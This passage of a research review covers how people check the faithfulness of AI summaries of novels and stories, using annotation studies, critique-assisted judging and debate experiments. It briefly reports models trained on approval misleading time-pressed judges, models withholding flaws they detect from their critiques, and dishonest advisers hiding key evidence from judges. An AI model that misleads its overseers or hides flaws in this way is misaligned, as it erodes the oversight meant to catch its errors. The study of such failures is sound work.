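| The state of a character, place or relationship | 38.6% | Phillip Hardwicke, believed dead, is alive | Bella Hardwicke is the one who is alive |
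| An event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about selling a manuscript | Patricia never confronts June |
| A cause or effect | 11.2% | A love story makes Jade curious about the house | A dream makes her curious |
| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Justine feels guilty about Amy's death | She doesn't feel guilty |

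Of the errors, 50.2% required indirect reasoning to refute and 36.8% required only a single step. The rest depended on a subjective judgment or on information from outside the book. Indirect reasoning could mean combining several facts. For example, according to one claim about *The Guest*, the characters Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences. The annotator rejected it because Jack comes from a wealthy family and Alex, as far as the book reveals, has not had a sheltered life like his. Indirect reasoning could also mean arguing that nothing in the book supports a claim, as one annotator did for the claim that a former intelligence officer was a skilled assassin.

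Choosing between "unfaithful" and "partly supported" was often a matter of judgment. One claim was that Lilly's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous. The annotator marked it unfaithful because the ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect for having abused Lilly. But the rest of the claim is correct, so another reader could reasonably have chosen "partly supported".

### Claims that no quotation can prove

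Annotators could not provide a quotation for 107 claims. Among the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed, only a little over half had quotations covering every part of the annotator's reasoning. When quotations were missing, it was often because the annotator had found no relevant passage. Many of the quotations they did find would be hard to follow for someone who hadn't read the book, because a claim refers to characters by name while the passage may use only "he" or "she".

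Annotators found broad claims the hardest to support with evidence. One knew immediately whether a book grappled with "the scars of colonialism", but had trouble choosing a passage to show it. Another thought the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the entire book.

Karpinska and colleagues measured how common this is using pairs of claims that readers mostly wrote themselves. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character. For 121 pairs, annotators judged how much of the book was needed to tell which claim was true. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs, a longer passage was enough for 40%, and the other 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The readers were trying to write challenging claims, so the share that required the whole book may be lower for ordinary summaries.

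A researcher who hasn't read the book can't check an annotator's work just by reading the quotations. Checking it properly takes a second person who has read the book. Models used as judges have the same difficulty, and none that Kim and colleagues tested could reliably detect unfaithful claims.

### What the comments added

In *Divine Rivals*, Iris exchanges letters with a mysterious man called Carver, who turns out to be Roman. GPT-4 Turbo's summary mentions Carver's letters and Iris's relationship with Roman, but leaves out that they are the same man. Someone checking the summary's claims could accept both without recording the omission. An annotator raised it in a free-text comment, complaining that a summary had missed "a huge plot point".

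The researchers read all the comments and noted which kinds of omission each mentioned. They left out two summaries that Claude 3 Opus had declined to merge. The overall shares below are calculated from their figures for each model.

| What was missing | Example from a comment | Share of summaries | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Alex nearly drowns at the start of *The Guest* | 47% | 33% to 65% |
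| Details of characters, events or objects | Carver and Roman are the same person | 33% | 17% to 38% |
| Characters | the main antagonists in a haunted-house novel | 13% | 4% to 23% |
| Themes | the recurring images of water, pools and beaches | 13% | 4% to 19% |
| Relationships | two couples in a fantasy romance are "mates" | 12% | 8% to 15% |

Annotators mentioned at least one omission in roughly 70% of the summaries. The true share is probably higher, because the annotators were not asked to list every omission and only one person commented on each summary. Even Claude 3 Opus, which made faithful claims 91% of the time, had omissions in about half of its summaries.

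The models rank differently on faithfulness and on reported omissions. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had equal shares of faithful claims, but annotators mentioned omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. With 26 summaries each, this difference could be due to chance. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but no more summaries with reported omissions than GPT-4.

Annotators who had read the book could also notice what every summary had left out. One said a GPT-4 summary was one of the stronger ones, but added that all the summaries of that book ignored the importance of one character's family.

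Free comments are hard to compare, because one annotator may mention a missing subplot and another may not bother. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead has annotators score each summary from 1 to 5 on whether it captures the points that a knowledgeable reader would consider essential. These scores are easier to average, but they don't show which events are missing.

### Too much about the ending

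Annotators also objected to how much space a summary gave to different parts of a book. They complained of too much emphasis on the ending in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (two). These counts are small, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

In an entry that Kim and colleagues provide with the dataset, an annotator writes that a summary of Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* "disproportionately addresses the epilogue" but that its claims are factual. A summary can give a distorted picture of a book even if every claim in it is accurate. The comments and labels need to be read together, because the same annotator had marked one claim unfaithful for calling *Wildfire* the first book in a series when it is the second.

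More recent models seem to have the same tendency. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used a model to match the sentences of 150 Wikipedia plot summaries, and of summaries by nine models, with the chapters they describe. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end, the average position was 0.54 for the human-written summaries and 0.57 for those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small and the matching was imperfect, but seven of the nine models favoured the end more than the human writers did. This method can cover many books because nobody has to read them, but it can't show whether a particular ending deserved the extra space, which the annotator of *Wildfire* could judge.

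Some summaries included material that wasn't part of the story. The researchers had left the acknowledgements, author biographies and other extra pages in the books, and except for Claude 3 Opus, these affected between 19% and 35% of each model's summaries. In a summary of Carissa Broadbent's fantasy novel *Six Scorched Roses*, GPT-4 Turbo invented an Instagram influencer and three other social media users, apparently because the book listed the author's accounts. The annotator pointed out that the story isn't set in a modern world.

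### How far the readers agreed

Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of the 26 books. They could compare the two readers' labels for 115 claims, less than 4% of the total. The readers agreed on 91.3% of these claims, with a kappa of 0.621.

Kappa is the lower figure because most claims were faithful, which makes chance agreement high. The paper gives no breakdown, but an invented example comes close to both figures. Suppose each reader doubts 15 of the 115 claims, and 10 of these are the same. Each then doubts 5 claims that the other accepts, so they agree on 105 of the 115, or 91.3%, with a kappa of about 0.62. Yet of the 20 claims that at least one reader doubts, both doubt only 10. The actual readers may therefore have agreed much less often about which claims were wrong than the 91.3% suggests.

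The researchers also tested whether each annotator labeled claims consistently. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries an annotator judged and looked for claims with the same meaning. They found 46, and the annotators had given each one the same label both times. This is good evidence that annotators weren't choosing labels carelessly, although a sample this small could still have missed an inconsistency rate of about 6%. Claims that appear in two models' summaries may also be about central parts of the plot, which are easier to judge. Consistent labels can still be wrong, because a reader who misremembers an event can make the same mistake twice.

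Karpinska and colleagues got much higher agreement from a similar check. They hired a second reader for each of six books, and these readers gave the expected answer for 148 of 152 claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96. However, their claims came in pairs, one true and one false, and the researchers gave the writers feedback to make the claims clear. The claims in FABLES came from models' summaries and were vaguer, and annotators could label them partly supported. Some of the disagreement in FABLES may therefore come from the claims and the choice of labels, not from the readers' knowledge of the books.

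Another limit of agreement between readers is that they can miss the same error. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues found in *STORYSUMM* that this happens even with short stories.

### Memory and choice of books

Kim and colleagues relied on annotators' own reports of which books they had read. They told annotators to make sure they had read the whole book closely, but expected them to judge most claims without rereading it. They don't say how long before the task the annotators had read the books. Some of the novels had come out more than a year before the researchers generated the summaries, so an annotator could have been judging from memories many months old.

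Hicke and colleagues cite research on memory suggesting that people who read longer narratives tend to remember the gist rather than precise details. The gist may be enough to recognise a missing theme or a distorted plot. Annotators could search the text to check smaller points, and 11 hours per book left time for some rereading. Searching works well for checking a detail such as who attended a party, but an annotator who has forgotten a scene won't think to search for it or notice that the summary omits it.

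Letting readers supply the books also determines which books researchers can study. Twelve of the 26 have romance among their listed genres, and only one is nonfiction. People who read a novel for pleasure may also care about different things than people who read it for work. Almost all the labels for each book come from one reader, so that reader's taste can affect which omissions seem important. Because the same reader judged all five summaries of a book, this is less of a problem for comparing models than for estimating how often summaries leave out something essential.

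This approach requires annotators who have already read the document, and Kim and colleagues found it difficult and expensive to get even two readers for the same recent novel. The people who know a court record best may be the lawyers in the case, who are not neutral about what a summary should include. A new or confidential document may have no outside readers to hire.

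## Errors that agreeing annotators miss

Finding errors that agreeing readers missed takes more readers, so Subbiah and colleagues chose texts for *STORYSUMM* that were short enough for several groups to check every summary. They had three models summarize each of 32 stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. The stories average 767 words and the 96 summaries average 139.

The instructions told annotators to judge only faithfulness and to ignore commentary, such as a closing sentence about the enduring bonds of friendship.

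### Choosing the annotators

The researchers first had four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork label whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four workers from a site labeled it faithful. By this rule, the Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful and the Upwork workers found 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they found 45% faithful.

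The paper's detailed results suggest that this comparison covered only the 33 summaries by the older models, so the percentages correspond to 32, 21 and 15 summaries. The researchers found 55% of all 96 summaries faithful. The difference between the researchers and the Upwork workers is therefore uncertain, but the Mechanical Turk workers judged almost every summary faithful.

Careful screening may not solve this. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) used a two-step process to select Mechanical Turk workers for judging summaries. The selected workers agreed strongly with one another but matched expert judgments less well than the researchers had expected.

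### Three ways of looking for errors

Subbiah and colleagues hired from Upwork for the rest of the project and compared three protocols for collecting judgments. In the first, three annotators checked each summary sentence by sentence and gave a reason for every rejection. Each earned $100 in total for the 96 summaries. If at least two of them rejected the same sentence, the summary counted as unfaithful. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign that the labels were sound.

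In the second protocol, three of the researchers acted as experts. They labeled whole summaries and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, which took about ten hours, or six minutes per summary. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the labels, compared with the 25% expected if they had flipped coins.

For the third, GPT-4 listed several possible inconsistencies in each summary. Three new annotators explained why they agreed or disagreed with each one and then labeled the summary as a whole.

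The researchers then merged the results, counting a summary as unfaithful if either the sentence-by-sentence annotators or the experts had said so. They also added errors from the third protocol, after reviewing them and dropping those they considered false. The share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5% (61 summaries) under the first protocol to 37.5% (36 summaries).

| Protocol | Fleiss' kappa | Marked faithful | Flagged, of the 60 finally counted as unfaithful | Flagged by this protocol alone |
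|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators checking each sentence | 0.85 | 63.5% | 35 | 2 |
| Experts | 0.27 before discussion | 55% | 43 | 4 |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 32% | 50 | 6 |

Annotators using the protocol with the highest agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. The kappas aren't directly comparable, because 0.85 is for single sentences and the other two are for whole summaries. The summaries average about six sentences, so if annotators all agree on 95% of sentences, they will agree on every sentence in only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of summaries. Even so, readers couldn't tell from a kappa of 0.85 that the annotators had missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Subbiah and colleagues say the first protocol found two-thirds of the errors, but 35 out of 60 is 58%.

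The published counts imply that all three protocols flagged 20 of the 60 summaries, two protocols flagged 28, and only one flagged the other 12. The sentence-by-sentence annotators passed 25 summaries, and both other protocols flagged 15 of those. Most of these misses therefore don't depend on a single group's opinion, although the two protocols may have objected to different sentences in the same summary. One of the three annotators may also have noticed some of the errors, since a single objection didn't count.

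Errors that everyone found tended to concern the main events, while those that only some annotators found were often small details or twists of meaning. Only the sentence-by-sentence annotators caught a summary that switched pronouns for a male narrator. Only the experts objected to "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The dog just thinks this is his name, because a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" to him with such feeling. Only the annotators with suggestions noticed a summary that had the same man reject and insult the main character, when the insult comes from his husband.

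### A missed error in a Valentine's Day story

The sentence-by-sentence annotators missed an error in Claude 2's summary of one of the stories. In the story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine and spends the next day dreaming of her. When she arrives, he stabs her, cuts out her heart and eats it with pasta, as he has done with a different woman every year. The summary includes the murder and the cannibalism, but it wrongly begins by describing a man "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day".

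By itself, the sentence fits the first half of the story, in which the narrator keeps repeating that her heart is his. The ending shows that he means this literally and was luring a victim. To catch the error, an annotator has to reread the summary's first sentence with the ending in mind, but has little reason to because the rest of the summary reports the murder correctly. Checking one sentence at a time may make the error harder to see, since an annotator looking for a passage that supports the sentence will find one. The mistake is obvious once somebody points out what the man was planning.

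ChatGPT's summary of the same story says that he prepares a meal "for her", and annotators caught this error under only one of the three protocols. Comparing several summaries doesn't always help either, because they can share an error. In another story, the narrator visits the grave of a cruel mother and hears her hurling abuse, but all three models described the encounter as comforting or fond.

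### When the suggested error is false

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions flagged 65 summaries, including 15 of the 36 that the researchers ultimately judged faithful. This is partly because the prompt required GPT-4 to name at least one possible inconsistency in every summary, even an accurate one.

In one story, a woman named Hope lives under a curse and steals the identities of dead girls. GPT-4 suggested three errors in a summary of the story, none of them real. The annotators rejected two but accepted the third, that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse. The objection sounds plausible because the curse was aimed at her father, but Hope says in the story that it condemned her to this life.

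Subbiah and colleagues still consider such suggestions useful for finding as many errors as possible, provided that somebody reviews the results. When false alarms matter more, they recommend checking each sentence or claim. They advise against using Mechanical Turk to judge faithfulness, and recommend combining several protocols and groups of annotators, because any one is likely to miss errors. If annotators locate and explain each error, their lists are easier to check and merge.

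### Errors and interpretations

Some of these errors are debatable. The killer in the Valentine's Day story says he will find "a new love" next year, so a reader could defend the summary's wording as reflecting the killer's own view of his actions.

*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returns to the same dataset to study this problem. Two of the researchers read the annotators' explanations and labeled each of the 568 summary sentences as objective or subjective. Most sentences that annotators had marked unfaithful were also subjective, meaning that people could reasonably disagree about them. For example, one summary describes an alien abduction, while the story mentions only a beam of light and strange figures.

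The most common cause of ambiguity was wording that overlaps with the story's meaning but also allows other readings. Other summaries assumed a small detail or left out part of why something happened. The least common cause was spelling out something that the story leaves open or only implies, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarizing rather than from the fiction.

Summaries written by people have the same problem. The researchers had three graduate students write 15 summaries, and three annotators judged the claims in them. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the claims, compared with 73% for the models' summaries of the stories. The difference could be due to chance.

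The researchers then had Claude 3.5 rewrite claims to remove the ambiguity. All three annotators agreed on 36% of the original claims and 57% of the rewritten ones. The share that at least two of them accepted as faithful rose from 20% to 89%. Many of the disputed claims therefore had a real fault that better wording could fix, even if "unfaithful" was too strong a word. The annotators still disagreed about 43% of the rewritten claims, so ambiguous wording doesn't explain all the disagreement.

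Another solution is to give annotators more than two labels. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) added one label for sentences that can be confirmed only with outside knowledge and another for sentences with several readings that would get different labels. For example, according to one summary, Jack Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament six times. The article says only that he collected his sixth green jacket, so the reader has to know that the jacket is the winner's prize. About 9% of the sentences that models wrote depended on outside knowledge. With only two labels, each annotator would have had to guess how much outside knowledge the researchers meant to allow.

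### What merging does to the count

The merging method also favors finding errors, because each additional protocol can add unfaithful summaries to the list but never remove any. If three protocols each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of the faithful summaries, the merged list would contain 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of them. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed only the errors from the protocol with suggestions. They accepted the other two sets, including their own, without review.

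A stricter rule counts a summary as unfaithful only when at least two protocols flagged it. Under this rule, 48 of the 96 summaries are unfaithful. The other 50% are faithful, which is still well below the 63.5% from the first protocol.

All three protocols may also have missed some errors. The sentence-by-sentence annotators flagged 24 of the experts' 43 unfaithful summaries, or 56%. If the 35 summaries they flagged were the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the total would be about 35 / 0.56 ≈ 63, only slightly more than the 60 in the merged list. But this estimate is probably too low, since errors that are hard for one group to see tend to be hard for the other too.

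Annotators sometimes reject accurate summaries, and merging cannot correct that mistake. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), models relabeled 160 examples from MNBM, an established summarization dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They concluded that 27 of the original labels (16.9%) were wrong. Only 17 of the 160 examples had originally been labeled consistent with the source, so at least 10 of the wrong labels must have rejected a consistent summary. The true number of wrong labels could be higher, because nobody rechecked the examples on which the models agreed with the original label.

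The small size of STORYSUMM makes its percentages uncertain. The first protocol found 58% of the unfaithful summaries, with a standard error of about 6 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because every story has three summaries. Only a few annotators and experts took part. Amateurs wrote the stories, which were sometimes confusing, although the researchers removed any that were too ambiguous for them to agree on. Annotators with a kappa of 0.85 still missed errors they could have found in three minutes of reading, but the rate of missed errors may be quite different for other texts.

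### Accepting a summary that is mostly right

Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs outside fiction. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four datasets in which every summary has a single label, faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one false sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that annotators instead label a summary faithful when most of it is right.

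To test this, they had five models score every sentence 1 if faithful and 0 if unfaithful, then took either the minimum or the average of each summary's scores. A summary with one false sentence out of three would have a minimum of 0 and an average of 0.67. On two datasets, the labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five models, which is much weaker evidence.

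The researchers then looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had rejected the same sentence. One of the datasets, HaluEval, needs separate treatment because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the source of its labels. In the other three, a person checked 51 of the rejected sentences and confirmed that 37 were unfaithful. The checker saw only sentences that the models had rejected, so the models' verdicts may have been as persuasive as GPT-4's suggestions were in STORYSUMM.

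### Writers judging summaries of their own stories

An author knows a story better than any annotator. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine experienced writers to judge models' summaries of the writers' own unpublished stories. The 25 stories were up to 9,900 tokens long. The writers needed 5 to 10 minutes to review the three summaries of a story, while the researchers, who had to read the story first, needed 60 to 90.

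The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis of the story's themes. They earned $50 per story, and seven of the nine also chose to highlight errors for extra pay. Together, the two tasks cost about $33 per summary, less than the $40 that Kim and colleagues paid people who had read a published novel.

Writers could recognize errors about things that their stories only imply. In one story, the sentence "The cold settled into me" is meant to show that the narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary said that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. Another story's unreliable narrator claims to want a small, normal life and says that a girl he has met is just like him, then adds that she loves traveling. GPT-4's summary said that they both want a simple life. As with the killer's talk of love, an annotator who looked for support for this claim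 would have found it in the narrator's own words. Claude's summary of a story about a woman who desperately needs money left out the medical debt that explains why.

Even the writers gave high ratings to summaries with errors. A 4 for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct. When the writers later highlighted errors, they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries they had given a 4, about the same as the 0.87 in those they had given a 3. They may have given a 4 to some summaries that were only mostly right, or they may have noticed the errors only once they had to look for them phrase by phrase.

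Each story had only one judge, so the study can't show how often a second reader would have agreed. This matters most for questions of meaning, because writers know what they intended and may not notice when it isn't on the page. One writer complained that a summary ended in contentment when the ending was "supposed to be contemplation". Finding out whether the contemplation comes across would require readers who hadn't written the story.

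## Giving human judges critiques and debates written by models

A document's author is rarely available to judge summaries of it, and readers who already know a particular novel are hard to find. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help ordinary annotators judge texts they can't fully check. One is critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in a summary. Another is debate, in which two people or two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

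Critiques and debates both rely on the idea that checking an objection is easier than thinking of it. An annotator who hasn't read the governess novel may never suspect that a summary leaves out the false name. If she has a model-written critique that identifies the omission and cites the passage revealing the false name, she only has to look up that passage.

### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested critiques on short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers trained the model in rounds, starting with human-written summaries. Annotators then examined the model's own summaries, decided whether each had a flaw and wrote critiques, and the model learned from those as well. Finally, annotators judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. In one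 example from the data, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

The experiment used texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Annotators had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it.

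Annotators who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. They found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Minor flaws increased the most, but annotators also found a larger number of serious ones. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content.

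Annotators can copy a critique with little effort, so the longer lists could mean only that they had become less careful. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw and describe the flaw. Other annotators found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques (standard error of 5 points for each). The summary writers also judged every critique, and considered 73% valid when annotators had worked alone and 71% when they had help.

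With help from model-written critiques, annotators listed more critiques per summary, but the share that were valid stayed about the same, so invalid critiques increased too. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, calculated from the same figures. Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, in texts that take about ten minutes to read.

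The critiques didn't save time either. Annotators took slightly longer with them because they had more flaws to write down. Saunders and colleagues note that the task took at most about ten minutes anyway, so there was little time to save. They also note that the model learned from the same group of annotators it later helped, so some of the benefit may have come from passing on the annotators' own careful work. For a book, the critiques might save a lot of time, but annotators would find it harder to tell which ones were valid.

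### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A model's critiques can help a judge only with the flaws they mention. To see how much a model left out of its critiques, Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries for the same question and chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers chose the summary with the less serious flaw.

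Choosing summaries by the model's estimates of their quality gave better results than choosing them by its critiques. The estimates therefore contained information about quality that the critiques did not. The difference was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that it would disappear as models improved. On two artificial tasks, adding large numbers and answering multiple-choice questions, the critiques did better than the estimates.

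Some of the difference may be harmless, because the model might have recognised the style of an annotator who tended to write poor summaries without detecting any particular flaw. But if it did detect a flaw in a summary of the governess novel and couldn't explain it, an annotator would have nothing to look up. She could lower the rating because the model's estimate was low, but then she would be trusting the model instead of checking it.

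### Two arguments and a short look at the story

The debate experiments used questions about stories instead of summaries, because a question can have a known right answer. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one when that answer was wrong.

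The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to read and search the story. Seeing quotations improved their accuracy, but seeing arguments as well did not improve it further. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

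Adding arguments to the quotations did not save time either. Judges took a median of 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotations, and 57 with quotations and arguments. They were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, much as annotators had favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of judges said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

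The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which might have made a lie harder to spot. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, chose the best 16 of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also decline to answer. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% with counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with only the story and the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the debate helped.

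### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, state how likely each answer seemed, and either continue or end the debate. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were on New York University's debate team.

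For comparison, judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This setup deliberately represents a bad case of relying on a model trained to win people's approval, whether or not its answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training a model on the approval of time-pressed judges can raise those judges' error rate.

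Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser (p = 0.04). The p-value was calculated as if the debates and adviser sessions were all independent, but the same people judged many of them, and the adviser sessions began months after the debates. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Having an opponent made it harder for a debater to leave out the passage that decided the question.

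Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and sessions with an adviser 4.0, but debaters wrote more in each round. Based on the averages, a debate had about 3,600 characters and a session with an adviser about 4,000. At 260 words a minute, a judge could read the text of a debate in under three minutes, compared with about 20 for the story, although she also had to write questions and wait for replies. Debaters quoted 3.5% of the story on average and advisers 5.8%, so better access to the text can't explain why debates worked better.

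The judges were often too sure of themselves. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they continued. A judge who stops immediately and calls it even scores −1. One who gives an answer a probability of 95% loses only 0.07 if it is right but 4.3 if it is wrong, plus the charge for continuing. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with an adviser. On average, then, a judge with an adviser would have scored better by calling it even at the start, despite choosing the right answer in 74% of the sessions.

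Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' wrong decisions, about 25 in each format. In 46% of the wrong decisions in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument. With an adviser, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage. The researchers expect more skilled debaters to leave out important evidence less often, but they expect judges to have even more trouble getting the key passage from more skilled advisers.

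When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with an adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotations. It also argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how well current models would debate.

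### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the judge could see and also in what the researchers compared debate with.

| | One argument each | With counter-arguments | Debate between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | up to 90 seconds | up to 5 minutes per judgment | quotations only |
| Judge could question the debaters | no | no | yes |
| Right answers with debate | 71.7% | 72.2% | 84% |
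| Compared with | the story and quotations | the story and quotations | one adviser, wrong half the time |
| Right answers in the comparison | 73.3% | 74.8% | 74% |

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotations and a few minutes with the text, while Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps someone who otherwise depends on an adviser who may be lying. These are different questions, so both answers can be correct. Nobody in the later experiment judged from the quotations alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 84% accuracy came from the arguments. Its judges also had more practice and could keep asking questions until they were satisfied, and either difference could have raised their accuracy.

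### From answers to summaries

A claim in a summary is like one of these questions because the source text either supports it or doesn't. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, for example, had 23 claims. A judge who could read a debate about each claim in three minutes would need a little over an hour, much less than it takes to read the novel. But somebody would have to write the debates, and debates about a whole novel might have to be much longer than those about a 5,000-word story.

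Debates might also help less with claims that depend on the whole book, as in nearly half of the pairs that Karpinska and colleagues collected. A debater could quote a scene in which the governess is kind to the children, and an opponent could quote one in which she isn't, but the judge still wouldn't know which was typical.

An omission is easier to debate than to notice. One debater can prove that the summary left something out by quoting the page that reveals the governess's real name. But if the opponent replies that this is a minor subplot, the judge has to decide how much it matters to a novel she hasn't read. Michael and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only QuALITY questions on which careful readers had agreed. A debate also can't establish whether the judge should prefer the more accurate of two summaries or the more complete one.

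### Judges who know what the model answered

An annotator usually sees the summary before checking it, and may assume that a capable model got it right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position in *Confirmation bias*, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right about 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would score about 75%.

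In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned a chatbot for about seven minutes per question and answered again. Half of them also read a model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Final accuracy was 73% for those who read the arguments and 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, people using the model were less accurate (71%) than the model alone.

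The arguments did help when the model was wrong. Each participant got one question that the model had answered incorrectly, and 72 of the 192 participants across both groups answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from several replies. Neither method would work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

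For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions at $17.50 per question. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list suggested finding the exact meaning of each disputed word.

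Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. At 20 minutes per question, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them.

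Researching the questions online also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may trust the conclusion more. The annotators who missed the error in the Valentine's Day story could have made the same mistake, because much of its summary was accurate. But the experiment doesn't prove this explanation. The questions were hard for non-experts, who may have been misled by what they found online. Ten people worked without GPT-4's answers, but that group was too small, and not randomly chosen, to show which explanation is right.

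Recchia and colleagues suggest other reasons why the list didn't help. It gave people more to think about, and experts considered only about 40% of its points likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. In the first group of participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared in the second group, whose members could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer and were told more clearly that they could take longer.

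In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. Participants may have gained mainly by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. An annotator who hasn't read the book doesn't have that knowledge.

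### Newer debates and shared critiques

In a larger recent experiment, debate changed some people's mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

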